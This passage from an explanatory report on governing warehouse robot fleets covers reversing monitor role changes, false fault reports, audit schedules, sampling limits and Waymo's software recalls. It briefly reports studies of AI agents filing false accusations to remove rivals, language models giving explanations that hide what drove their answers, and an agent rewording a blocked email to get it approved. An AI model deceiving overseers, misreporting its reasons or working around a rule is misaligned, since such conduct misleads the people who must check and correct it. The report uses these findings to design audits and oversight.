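A stop command is complete when the motor stops, but reversing a role change does not undo what other robots have already done in response to it. By the time someone returns the role of watching the aisle to M, N has given up a delivery to take that role, and the planner has given the delivery to another cart. M may also be carrying boxes at the far end of the building, where it cannot watch the aisle.

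Reversing a decision also requires its own authority. Anyone near a cart may stop it, but appointing a monitor means deciding that people can rely on that robot. Under the duty register, the site safety manager approves robots for that role. A supervisor who disagrees with the transfer should therefore be able to close the aisle, but not to reinstate M without the manager's approval.

A reversal is most dangerous while only some of the robots have received it. The aisle has no monitor if N stops monitoring before M starts, and two if M starts first. Having two is mostly harmless as long as the carts obey a halt from either. But if either can also lift the other's halt, M might restart the carts after N has stopped them for a person M can't see.

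Whether a brief overlap or a brief gap is safer depends on the role. A monitor protects people by stopping things, so an overlap is safer. The program that grants claims to loads should have a gap, during which no cart may start a push, because two of these programs running at once could grant the same pallet to both A and B.

If a rule wrongly closes a district to robotaxis and 40 cars take another route, reopening it to all of them at once could cause a jam, so the operator should let them back in gradually. In a drone group that has replaced its leader, the new leader may have spread the other drones over a different area, so the old leader needs their current positions before it takes over again.

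### Returning the monitor role to M

Suppose the fleet engineer opens a notice of the transfer at 14:04 and finds that all three reports against M came from one cart with a dirty camera. She could then reverse the transfer as follows.

1. She checks that N is watching the aisle, for instance by having it detect a test target at the entrance. If N fails or doesn't answer, she closes the aisle.
2. She signs an order that names the transfer, the faulty reports and the version of the rules. The site safety manager countersigns it.
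3. M hands over its current job, returns to its post and takes the same test. It may have developed a real fault since 14:00, or somebody may have parked a pallet in front of its post.
4. M accepts the role and watches the aisle together with N. Until the handover ends, only a person can lift a halt.
5. Every cart in the aisle acknowledges M as a monitor. Any cart that does not respond stops. N then stands down.
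6. The engineer follows the record forward from 14:00 to find other decisions that depended on the transfer. She cancels those that could still cause harm and leaves completed deliveries alone.
7. The governance layer adds a correction to the record, and the three reports no longer count against M. The original entries stay.

If M needs two minutes to return and the checks take another three, the engineer can finish by about 14:10. The first step might have prevented the accident even if she had decided against the reversal. If N had never received notice of its role, she would have found out at 14:04 and closed the aisle.

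Each appointment needs a number. If M's original appointment was number 1 and N's was number 2, M's reinstatement is number 3. A cart that has already received number 3 can then discard a delayed copy of N's appointment that arrives at 14:12. Without the numbers, that cart might start treating N as the monitor again.

The correction must not change who held the duty before it. N was the monitor until it stood down, so an investigator should still judge N's conduct during those ten minutes by the monitor's duties. If the reversal erased the transfer, the record would show M as responsible for an aisle it was not watching.

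Qin and colleagues' protocol would make only part of this safer. It would require the operator's signature on M's request to return, but it doesn't guarantee that a role has only one holder or that N stands down. The operator would have to add those conditions.

### Approval, veto or reversal afterwards

People can approve an institutional action before it takes effect, veto it during a fixed delay, or reverse it afterwards. The choice depends on how soon the fleet has to act and how much harm a wrong decision could do before someone corrects it.

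| Decision | How urgent | Harm if wrong | Best form of control | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a cart with a suspected brake fault | Seconds | Lost work | Reversal afterwards | The cart stays suspended |
| Appoint a new monitor | Minutes, if the aisle can close | An unprotected worker | Approval beforehand | The aisle closes |
| Move idle carts to another zone for the night shift | Hours | Some delay in the morning | Veto within 30 minutes | The carts move |
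| Let a suspended cart return to work | Not urgent | A faulty cart among people | Approval beforehand | The cart stays suspended |
| Change the number of reports that removes a monitor | Days | Every monitor is affected | Approval by two people, after tests | The old rule continues |

The last column matters because supervisors are often busy. With a veto, an action goes ahead unless someone objects, so an overloaded supervisor approves everything by default. A veto therefore suits only decisions that are safe to carry out without review. For other decisions, the fleet should wait in a safe state until a person approves the action.

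An operator can approve only a few of a fleet's role changes. Qin and colleagues designed their protocol for fleets in which each robot changes role at least once every ten seconds. With 100 robots, that is 600 changes a minute. If half of them add powers and 29% of those need a live signature, the operator receives 87 requests a minute but can handle only six if each takes ten seconds. So the operator has to reserve approval for the few roles on which someone's safety depends.

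Reversing a decision afterwards takes little effort on an ordinary day, but someone has to know about the decision first. The governance layer should notify a named person of every suspension and role change, and include the evidence and the latest time when reversing the decision would still be useful. If nobody has opened the notice by then, the layer should fall back on the safe option, which for a monitor means closing the aisle. Less urgent decisions can wait for a periodic review.

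### False reports

The three reports against M might have been lies. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) reported that AI agents made false accusations to remove their competitors. The experiments used language models in simulations of social media marketing, rival chatbot services and a shared fishery. Agents could report each other for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version, one report permanently removed the accused agent.

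Half the agents in each simulation were meant to misbehave. Some had instructions to win at all costs. The researchers had trained others on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting. These agents still filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, and the reporting system removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because overfishing by others harmed the agents that reported it, so accurate reports served their interests.

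They compared the simplest version with four defences. In one, a small language model checked each report before removing anyone. Another also removed the reporter if the check failed. The other two gave each agent a reputation, which fell after false reports and determined whether its next report was worth checking. The most successful version made each further false report more costly:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

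Here *v* is the number of valid reports, *f* the number of false ones and *k* the weight of a false report. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, and a check begins when the reputations behind the reports against one agent add up to 2/3. With *k* = 3, an agent that has made three false reports and no valid ones falls to 2/21. It would then need seven more reports to trigger a check.

The table shows how well each version separated rule-breakers from honest agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns are for the agents trained on bad advice and code. The last column is the lowest score across 12 combinations of setting and type of dishonest agent.

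| Version | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove after any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reputation with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that lied constantly, but it punished honest mistakes as harshly as lies. The version with growing penalties was best or second best in 11 of the 12 combinations, but it still removed some honest agents. Because removal was permanent, the experiments can't show how much an appeal would have helped.

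Simulated marketing agents differ greatly from warehouse carts, most of which aren't programmed to make false accusations. A vendor might have a motive to program them that way, though, if its carts got more work whenever a competitor's were suspended. Accidental false reports are more likely, and a rule that only counts reports would treat three false ones, deliberate or accidental, the same as three genuine ones. The warehouse should require reports from at least two robots that have separate sensors and preferably come from different vendors, and it should test M before replacing it.

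Relying on a robot's reputation is riskier where people's safety is at stake, because a robot that has often been wrong may still be the only one to detect a real fault. Any report that a monitor has failed should therefore make the carts slow down until another robot or a person has checked the monitor. The reporting cart's reputation should affect only whether the monitor loses its role. If the dirty camera explains the false reports, the engineer should restore the cart's reputation once someone has cleaned the camera.

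### Does human override weaken the rules?

If managers can set a rule aside whenever it is inconvenient, the rule soon binds only the robots. A manager who is behind on deliveries might reinstate a suspended cart without repairing its brakes. Ghoroghi's proposal depends on some rules that are harder to change than ordinary ones and that bind every agent in a building, no matter who made the agent. Pierucci and colleagues likewise want consequences to follow predictably from the rules.

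The deterrence condition makes the worry more precise. If people cancel a fraction *r* of justified sanctions, it becomes:

probability of a sanction × its cost × (1 − *r*) ≥ gain from the violation

Lenient managers can undo the effect of a well-designed rule. If they forgive half the justified penalties, the $500 penalty for taking unclaimed loads has to rise to $1,000 to remain as effective.

But correcting a mistaken decision is different from suspending the rule behind it. When the engineer reinstates M because the reports were false, she applies the rule that only a faulty monitor should lose its role, which the governance layer had applied to bad evidence. Ruling out all reversals would not make the fleet's rules stronger, and it would leave every mistake caused by its sensors uncorrected.

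The rule file should state who can reverse a decision, what evidence they need and which decisions they may not reverse. In Ghoroghi's example, a program acting for the tenants can agree to a slightly warmer room, but changing the 28°C limit requires notice, the consent of every affected group and a person's approval. The warehouse could let one supervisor close an aisle, require two signatures to reinstate a robot, and allow nobody to authorise a push towards a person. The rules would then apply to the operator's staff as they do to the carts, and staff reversals would appear in the same log.

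These limits work only if the operator cannot secretly bypass them. An operator that controls the software can change the rule file, and someone with a stolen key can approve anything, which Qin and colleagues admit their protocol does not prevent. The vendors should therefore keep hashes of the file, and an outsider whom all the companies accept should decide appeals against the operator.

An emergency may still require something that the rules forbid. For example, firefighters might need to push a cart's load through an aisle that the rules have closed to reach someone. The rule file can give the incident commander the power to reopen the aisle, which expires after 15 minutes unless she renews it. Even then, the carts' own protection against hitting people should stay on.

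## Making audits of the fleet's decisions routine

The fleet engineer discovered the false reports against M only because she opened a notice. Most of a fleet's decisions never reach a person, and many of the bad ones hurt nobody at the time. If a rule removes a working monitor on a quiet Sunday, no one is hurt, but the same rule can remove one when the aisle is full of people. Regular audits let people find such decisions without waiting for an injury.

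### A working schedule

The table gives a suggested schedule for a warehouse with about 100 robots. A near miss here means a person came within half a metre of a moving cart.

| Check | Trigger | Reviewer | Evidence | Output | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Every command, role change and suspension | A program separate from the governance layer, for which the fleet engineer answers | The record entry, the rule file and the duty register | Complied, violated or undecidable | One second; a person sees any missed safety duty within ten minutes |
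| Weekly sample | Every Monday | A trained reviewer who neither wrote nor approved the rules | 300 random decisions and every change of a safety role | A list of faults and an upper limit on the fault rate | Friday |
| Override drill | Once a month, unannounced, and after any change in staffing | A safety officer from another site | The time people need to stop an aisle, clear a queue of alerts and reverse a planted bad role change | Pass or fail, and a limit on carts per supervisor | The same day |
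| Full review | An injury, a near miss or a missed safety duty | A team from the operator, the vendors and the insurer, with an outside leader | The sealed record, replays and interviews | Causes, breaches and proposed rule changes | Restrictions within 24 hours, findings within 60 days |
| Outside audit | Once a year, and after a major change to the rules | A firm that the insurer chooses | The firm's own sample and drill, and all open findings | A report to the operator, the vendors and the insurer | 30 days; the operator answers every finding within another 30 |

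The automatic check must raise very few false alarms. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks software agents' actions before they run. It stopped all 48 planted attacks but raised an alarm for 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. In a fleet that sends 5,000 messages a minute, that rate would produce 60 false alarms a minute. The automatic check should therefore apply only precise rules, such as whether N accepted its role before M stopped watching, and leave vaguer questions to the weekly reviewer.

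Someone also has to check the program. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. The operator can insert a known violation every day and see whether the program reports it.

For the weekly sample, software should pick random decisions throughout the week, just after the fleet makes them, and save the matching video. If the reviewer picked the decisions on Monday instead, most of the video would be gone, because the robots overwrite it after 24 hours. One minute of video from one camera for each of 300 decisions takes up about 11 gigabytes.

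Unlike the acceptance test of the stop functions, the override drill tests people on an ordinary shift, and it also covers reversals. The safety officer plants a notice of a wrong role change among the day's real notices, and the engineer passes if she corrects the change before it would be too late.

A full review takes a lot of work, so the team should set a threshold for starting one. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) points out that nobody can reasonably call a taxi driver to account for a 25-minute trip if the estimate was 20 to 30 minutes. Similarly, a cart that takes a slower route within its limits needs no review. If missed duties become too frequent to review individually, the team should review those with the same cause together, and the operator should slow the carts until the number falls.

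### What counts as an adequate reason

Every review has to explain why something happened, and an adequate explanation has five parts. The table gives them for the transfer of the monitor role, again assuming that all three reports came from one cart with a dirty camera.

| Part of the answer | The transfer from M to N |
|---|---|
| Rule version in force | Version 12: replace a monitor after three fault reports |
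| Facts to which the layer applied the rule | Three reports before 14:00, each claiming that a person was in the aisle and M sent no halt |
| Evidence for those facts | The reporting cart's images, M's images and the entrance sensor's count |
| Alternatives open at the time | Test M, slow the carts, close the aisle, or check N before appointing it |
| People who could have intervened | The fleet engineer and the supervisor, who could both have closed the aisle between 14:00 and 14:20 |

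The auditor first uses the hash in the log entry to confirm that version 12 of the rule was in force, then reruns the decision with only two reports. If M keeps the role, the third report triggered the transfer. Otherwise, something else caused it, and the answer in the table is wrong.

She then checks whether the reports were true. The entrance sensor counted nobody at any of the three times, and M's images show an empty aisle. The reporting cart's images all show the same dark patch in the same corner, although the cart stood in a different place each time. The patch was dirt on the lens, which the cart's software misclassified as a person. M was right not to send a halt. The governance layer had counted one fault in another robot as three faults in M.

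The alternatives show that the rule needs correcting, because version 12 let the governance layer do nothing after three reports except replace the monitor. The layer followed this rule and still made a bad decision. An automatic check would have passed the transfer, since every step complied. Only a reviewer who looked at the evidence behind the reports could have found the mistake, so the schedule sends the reviewer every change of a safety role.

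Even she would have been too late to protect this worker, because the pallet fell after 20 minutes and her deadline is Friday. She could have prevented the accident only if the dirty camera had already caused another monitor to lose its role the week before.

Some planners use language models, which can write a fluent explanation of any decision. This explanation is not an adequate reason, because the model writes it afterwards and it may not match what determined the decision. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that when the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average.

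An auditor can still use a written explanation as a lead. If the planner writes that it chose N because N was closest to the aisle, she can move N farther away in a replay and see whether the choice changes.

### The Auditability Card

An audit can also fail because the record lacks information the auditor needs. Nian and colleagues list five conditions for a defensible verdict and turn them into a card of six questions that the makers of a system should answer publicly. They write about software agents, but the questions apply to a fleet with little change.

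| Question on the card | Condition it tests | Answer for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Action recoverability | Every command and role change, with inputs and effects |
| Which phases of the work does the record cover? | Lifecycle coverage | Normal work, refusals, retries, handovers and approvals, but not direct radio between carts |
| Which rules can a program check? | Policy checkability | "M watches until N accepts", but not "drive considerately near people" |
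| How far back does responsibility lead? | Responsibility attribution | To the person answerable in the duty register, but not to individual programmers at a vendor |
| What protects the record from changes? | Evidence integrity | Signatures, and hashes that the vendors and the insurer keep |
| What happens if logs are missing? | All five, under stress | Other robots hold copies of recent messages, but lost video stays lost |

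A card with no gaps in the right-hand column is probably inaccurate. The gaps are the most useful part, because an insurer or a buyer can see from them in advance which disputes the record could not settle.

Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a software agent tries to send an email, a rule blocks the email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell ordinary work from an attempt to get around the rule. A cart that asks three times for permission to enter a closed aisle, and gets it the third time, raises the same doubt.

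Nian and colleagues also insist on a third verdict besides "complied" and "violated". If the record lacks a field that a rule depends on, the verdict is "undecidable", however many other entries there are. For example, if the fleet does not record acceptances of roles, nobody can determine whether any transfer followed the rule that M must watch until N accepts. The operator should treat many undecidable cases as a fault in the record and add the missing field.

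Nian and colleagues support their proposal with three sets of measurements. A code scanner found 617 possible security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. This is only indirect evidence, since a project can have security problems and still keep good records. The checking program that stopped the 48 attacks also kept a signed log. It took 23 milliseconds or less for 99% of actions, which is fast enough for a robot that has half a second to halt an aisle.

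Nian and colleagues tested a way to identify which agent wrote what when logs are missing. They hid a statistical signal in the text that each of four to six agents wrote, then tried to trace the finished text back to its writers. They attributed 82–87% of the words and word fragments correctly, but only 21–24% in a harder test without any agent names, where other methods reached at most about 4%. Even 21–24% is far too low to assign blame, and carts that exchange short commands leave little text in which to hide a signal.

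All three tools come from the researchers who propose the card, and nobody has yet used the tools together to audit a working system from start to finish. Nian and colleagues also don't say how complete a record must be. The case for the card therefore rests mainly on the sound argument that later analysis cannot recover a field that nobody stored.

### How many decisions to review

With a good record, the reviewer still has time for only a small part of it. If a fraction *p* of all decisions is faulty, the chance that *n* random decisions contain no fault is:

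(1 − *p*)ⁿ

As in the tests of the stop command, 300 decisions without a fault give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the reviewer needs ten times as many decisions:

0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05

A convenient approximation is *n* ≈ 3/*p*. The upper limit rises to about 1.6% if she finds one fault in 300, and to 2.1% if she finds two.

At three minutes per decision, reviewing 300 decisions takes 15 hours and reviewing 3,000 takes 150. To reach 3,000, the operator could employ four reviewers or combine ten weeks of clean samples. Combining samples works only if the software and rules stay the same. An update in week six restarts the count for every decision it affects.

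The sample must also be random, but a random sample can miss rare decisions. Suppose the governance layer makes 10,000 decisions a week, of which 40 change who holds a safety role. A random sample of 300 would include about one of these on average, and none in three weeks out of ten. This is another reason to review all 40 and sample only the rest.

Rare faults are still hard to find. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the layer makes ten bad decisions a week, but a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a related limit for AI models that report how confident they are. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. No method can reliably detect poor calibration if the expected number of errors in the sample is much below one. Better models make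 fewer errors, so checking their calibration requires larger samples.

Wang also shows why a model can't audit itself without outside evidence. Suppose N reports a thousand times that it is 99% sure the aisle is empty. The log looks the same whether the aisle was empty 990 times or 600 times. Another AI model that reads only this log can't tell the difference either. The auditor needs separate evidence of whether the aisle was empty, such as data from the entrance sensor or the judgment of a person who watches the video.

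Choosing the test cases helps. Leaving out constant factors, Wang gives the smallest calibration error that an auditor can measure as:

with cases as they come: (*L* × *ε* / *m*)^(1/3)

with cases the auditor chooses: (*ε* / *m*)^(1/2)

Here *m* is the number of cases, *ε* is the model's error rate, and *L* limits how sharply the calibration error can change with the reported confidence. With 3,000 cases, an error rate of 0.1% and *L* = 1, the results are about 0.7 and 0.06 percentage points. An auditor who takes the cases as they come could therefore miss a calibration error several times as large as the error rate. In the warehouse, she should watch N on ordinary days, but also pick images about which N was uncertain and send a dummy in a dark coat into the aisle.

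These results come from a preprint by a single author, who tested them on language models answering exam-style questions. They concern calibration, which is harder to measure than the number of bad decisions, so the exact formulas may not carry over to a fleet. The general advice does carry over, including Wang's point that every audit result goes out of date. If the operator can tolerate a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the fault rate, and the rate could drift by 0.1 points a month as lenses wear and shelves move, a result is out of date after five months and an annual audit alone is not enough.

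### From a finding to a changed rule

A reviewer who finds a fault has to make sure it leads to a change. Cranefield and Oren describe how people do this when they hold each other to account, and propose that robots and software agents take part in the same process. First, the party that acted gives its account. The other side questions it, then reaches a judgement and chooses a remedy. The remedy can correct the error, compensate the victim, penalise someone or prevent a repetition.

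They illustrate the process with an invented earthquake. A robot carrying medical supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that is not on its map. The delivery arrives hours late, and the injured people's condition worsens. The human operator asks the robot why it did not request a new map from the drones. It answers that its rules allow such a request only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for earthquakes.

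The questioning mattered because the robot had broken no rule. An investigator who looked only for breaches would have closed the case, and the next robot to meet an obstacle would still have been using an old map.

The operator also orders the drones to map more often for a week and to postpone maintenance. A few days later several drones fail, because nobody asked a technician how the delay would affect them. A remedy can cause the next accident, so the operator should test it like any other change.

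For the warehouse, the finding leads to version 13 of the rule, which adds a second reporting robot and a test of the monitor as safeguards against false reports. Before the rule takes effect, the engineer can apply it to last year's record and count how many wrong transfers it would have prevented and how many real faults it would have left in place longer. If it would have delayed the removal of five broken monitors, she knows that people would have depended five times on the carts slowing down after a report.

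Cranefield and Oren warn that organisations tend to add a layer of bureaucracy after every failure, and suggest aiming each remedy at those who need it. The warehouse could require a daily lens check only for the cart model whose software mistakes dirt for people. Each new rule could also lapse on a set date unless the weekly samples show that it still prevents failures.

### One fault in every vehicle

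Some findings about one robot have to be applied to others. A mechanic who finds a worn brake on one cart checks the other carts and may find two more, but if a cart's software mistakes dirt for a person, every cart with that version has the same fault. Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 show how this works for robotaxis. In a software recall, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and corrects it, usually without bringing any car into a workshop.

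On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and was swept away. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that regulators estimated 100% of them had the defect. One event was enough to recall them all because every car would have treated the water in the same way. The important number is therefore how often a car meets a flooded road rather than how many cars have the fault.

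An operator can correct a whole fleet as quickly as a fault spreads through it. On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive. But another of its cars had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The recall concerned faster roads, so the earlier case may have been different, but a rule requiring a full review of every near miss would have given Waymo 16 days before the accident to find out.

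| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 2,895 | NHTSA is examining whether the update worked |
| April 2026 | Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Restrictions since the day of the accident |
| June 2026 | Entering closed construction zones on freeways | 3,871 | Freeway service resumed in summer, then similar incidents followed |
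| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No final remedy; cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | Moving off after an officer's signal to stop | 4,488 | Update complete |

The June recall followed at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). Waymo returned to freeways in the summer. The filing for the November recall lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, 2026). California then barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

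Before resuming such a service, a company could use the sampling calculation to set a test for its cars, which would have to handle 300 varied lane closures without a mistake, on a test track or in a good simulation. Cars that pass could still have a failure rate just under 1%, which may be too high with thousands of them on the road.

It is unclear whether the fix in the school bus recall worked at all. Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

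Neither statement settles the matter. The fleet has grown and the period after the update is long, so most incidents could have happened after the update even if each car now makes fewer mistakes. A car can also pass a school bus without anyone issuing a citation. The useful figure is the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, compared before and after the update. Waymo should be able to calculate this from its own records.

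Waymo was slow to issue its recall over hand signals. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Other traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it drove forward into a collision. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months later. The company filed the recall on 19 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times. A 24-hour deadline for restrictions would have forced Waymo to decide sooner, for instance to make cars stopped by an officer wait for a remote assistant before moving off.

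In the warehouse, every full review should therefore list all the robots running the same software version, including those at other sites. The contract should require the vendor to warn its other customers, because the vendor may not want to.

### Separating investigation from blame

A full review depends on people telling the truth about their own mistakes, so aviation separates safety investigations from blame. Under the international rules, Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is preventing accidents. In the United States, courts hearing claims for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, but they may use its factual reports. Pilots and mechanics can report errors in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

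Critics object that someone has to decide which mistakes deserve this protection. Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, argues that the line between an honest mistake and negligence is someone's judgment rather than a fact investigators discover. An organisation that draws the line for its own staff may protect its managers. Victims' families can also feel that an investigation without blame denies them justice. In 2007, three years after the safety investigation into the collision above Überlingen ended, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including three managers.

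Part of this conflict is easier to resolve for a fleet, because robots log the same data whether or not a court can read it. The operator can therefore share log entries, replays and test results with the safety team, the insurer and the court. Only the interviews need protection, so the safety team keeps them confidential, and anyone who wants to establish liability has to conduct separate ones. The protection should not cover people who hide or destroy evidence.

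Different bodies may also handle fixing a fault and understanding it. NHTSA can require a recall, while the National Transportation Safety Board can only make recommendations. Both are investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

### How audits become empty

An operator can complete every scheduled audit and learn nothing. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The companies involved had recently finished a lengthy written argument that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that this work had become a paperwork exercise because everyone already assumed the Nimrod was safe. About 40% of the hazards listed in the document were still unresolved, and the independent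 adviser had approved the work without reading the reports.

In the warehouse, a sign of this would be a reviewer who gets through 300 decisions in an hour or finds no faults for months. The operator can test her by planting 20 bad decisions in the sample. If she finds 16, she misses about a fifth of all faults, and the upper limit after a clean week rises from 1% to 1.25%. The planted decisions must look like real ones, or she will learn to recognise them, as some attribution programs learned to recognise planted errors.

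Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the company they audit chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that emissions were within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

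The same warning signs would appear in a fleet. If override drills keep recording response times of 9.8 seconds against a ten-second limit, someone should repeat the measurement. It is also a warning sign if the auditor sells software to the operator or has held the contract for many years. Letting the insurer choose the auditor is an improvement, but insurers also want to keep their customers. Several warehouses could instead pay into a fund that assigns auditors by lot.

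An audit is useless if nobody has to act on it. Signs of this are findings that return every year, deadlines that keep moving, and cases that end with a reminder to staff. Each finding should name a person, a date and what happens if that person does nothing. For example, if the rule that counted one dirty lens three times is not corrected within 30 days, the governance layer could lose its power to replace monitors, so that the aisle closes whenever the layer flags a monitor as suspect. The operator would lose work with each closure and so have a good reason to correct the rule. Three months after the correction, the reviewer should check a new sample of role changes before closing the finding.
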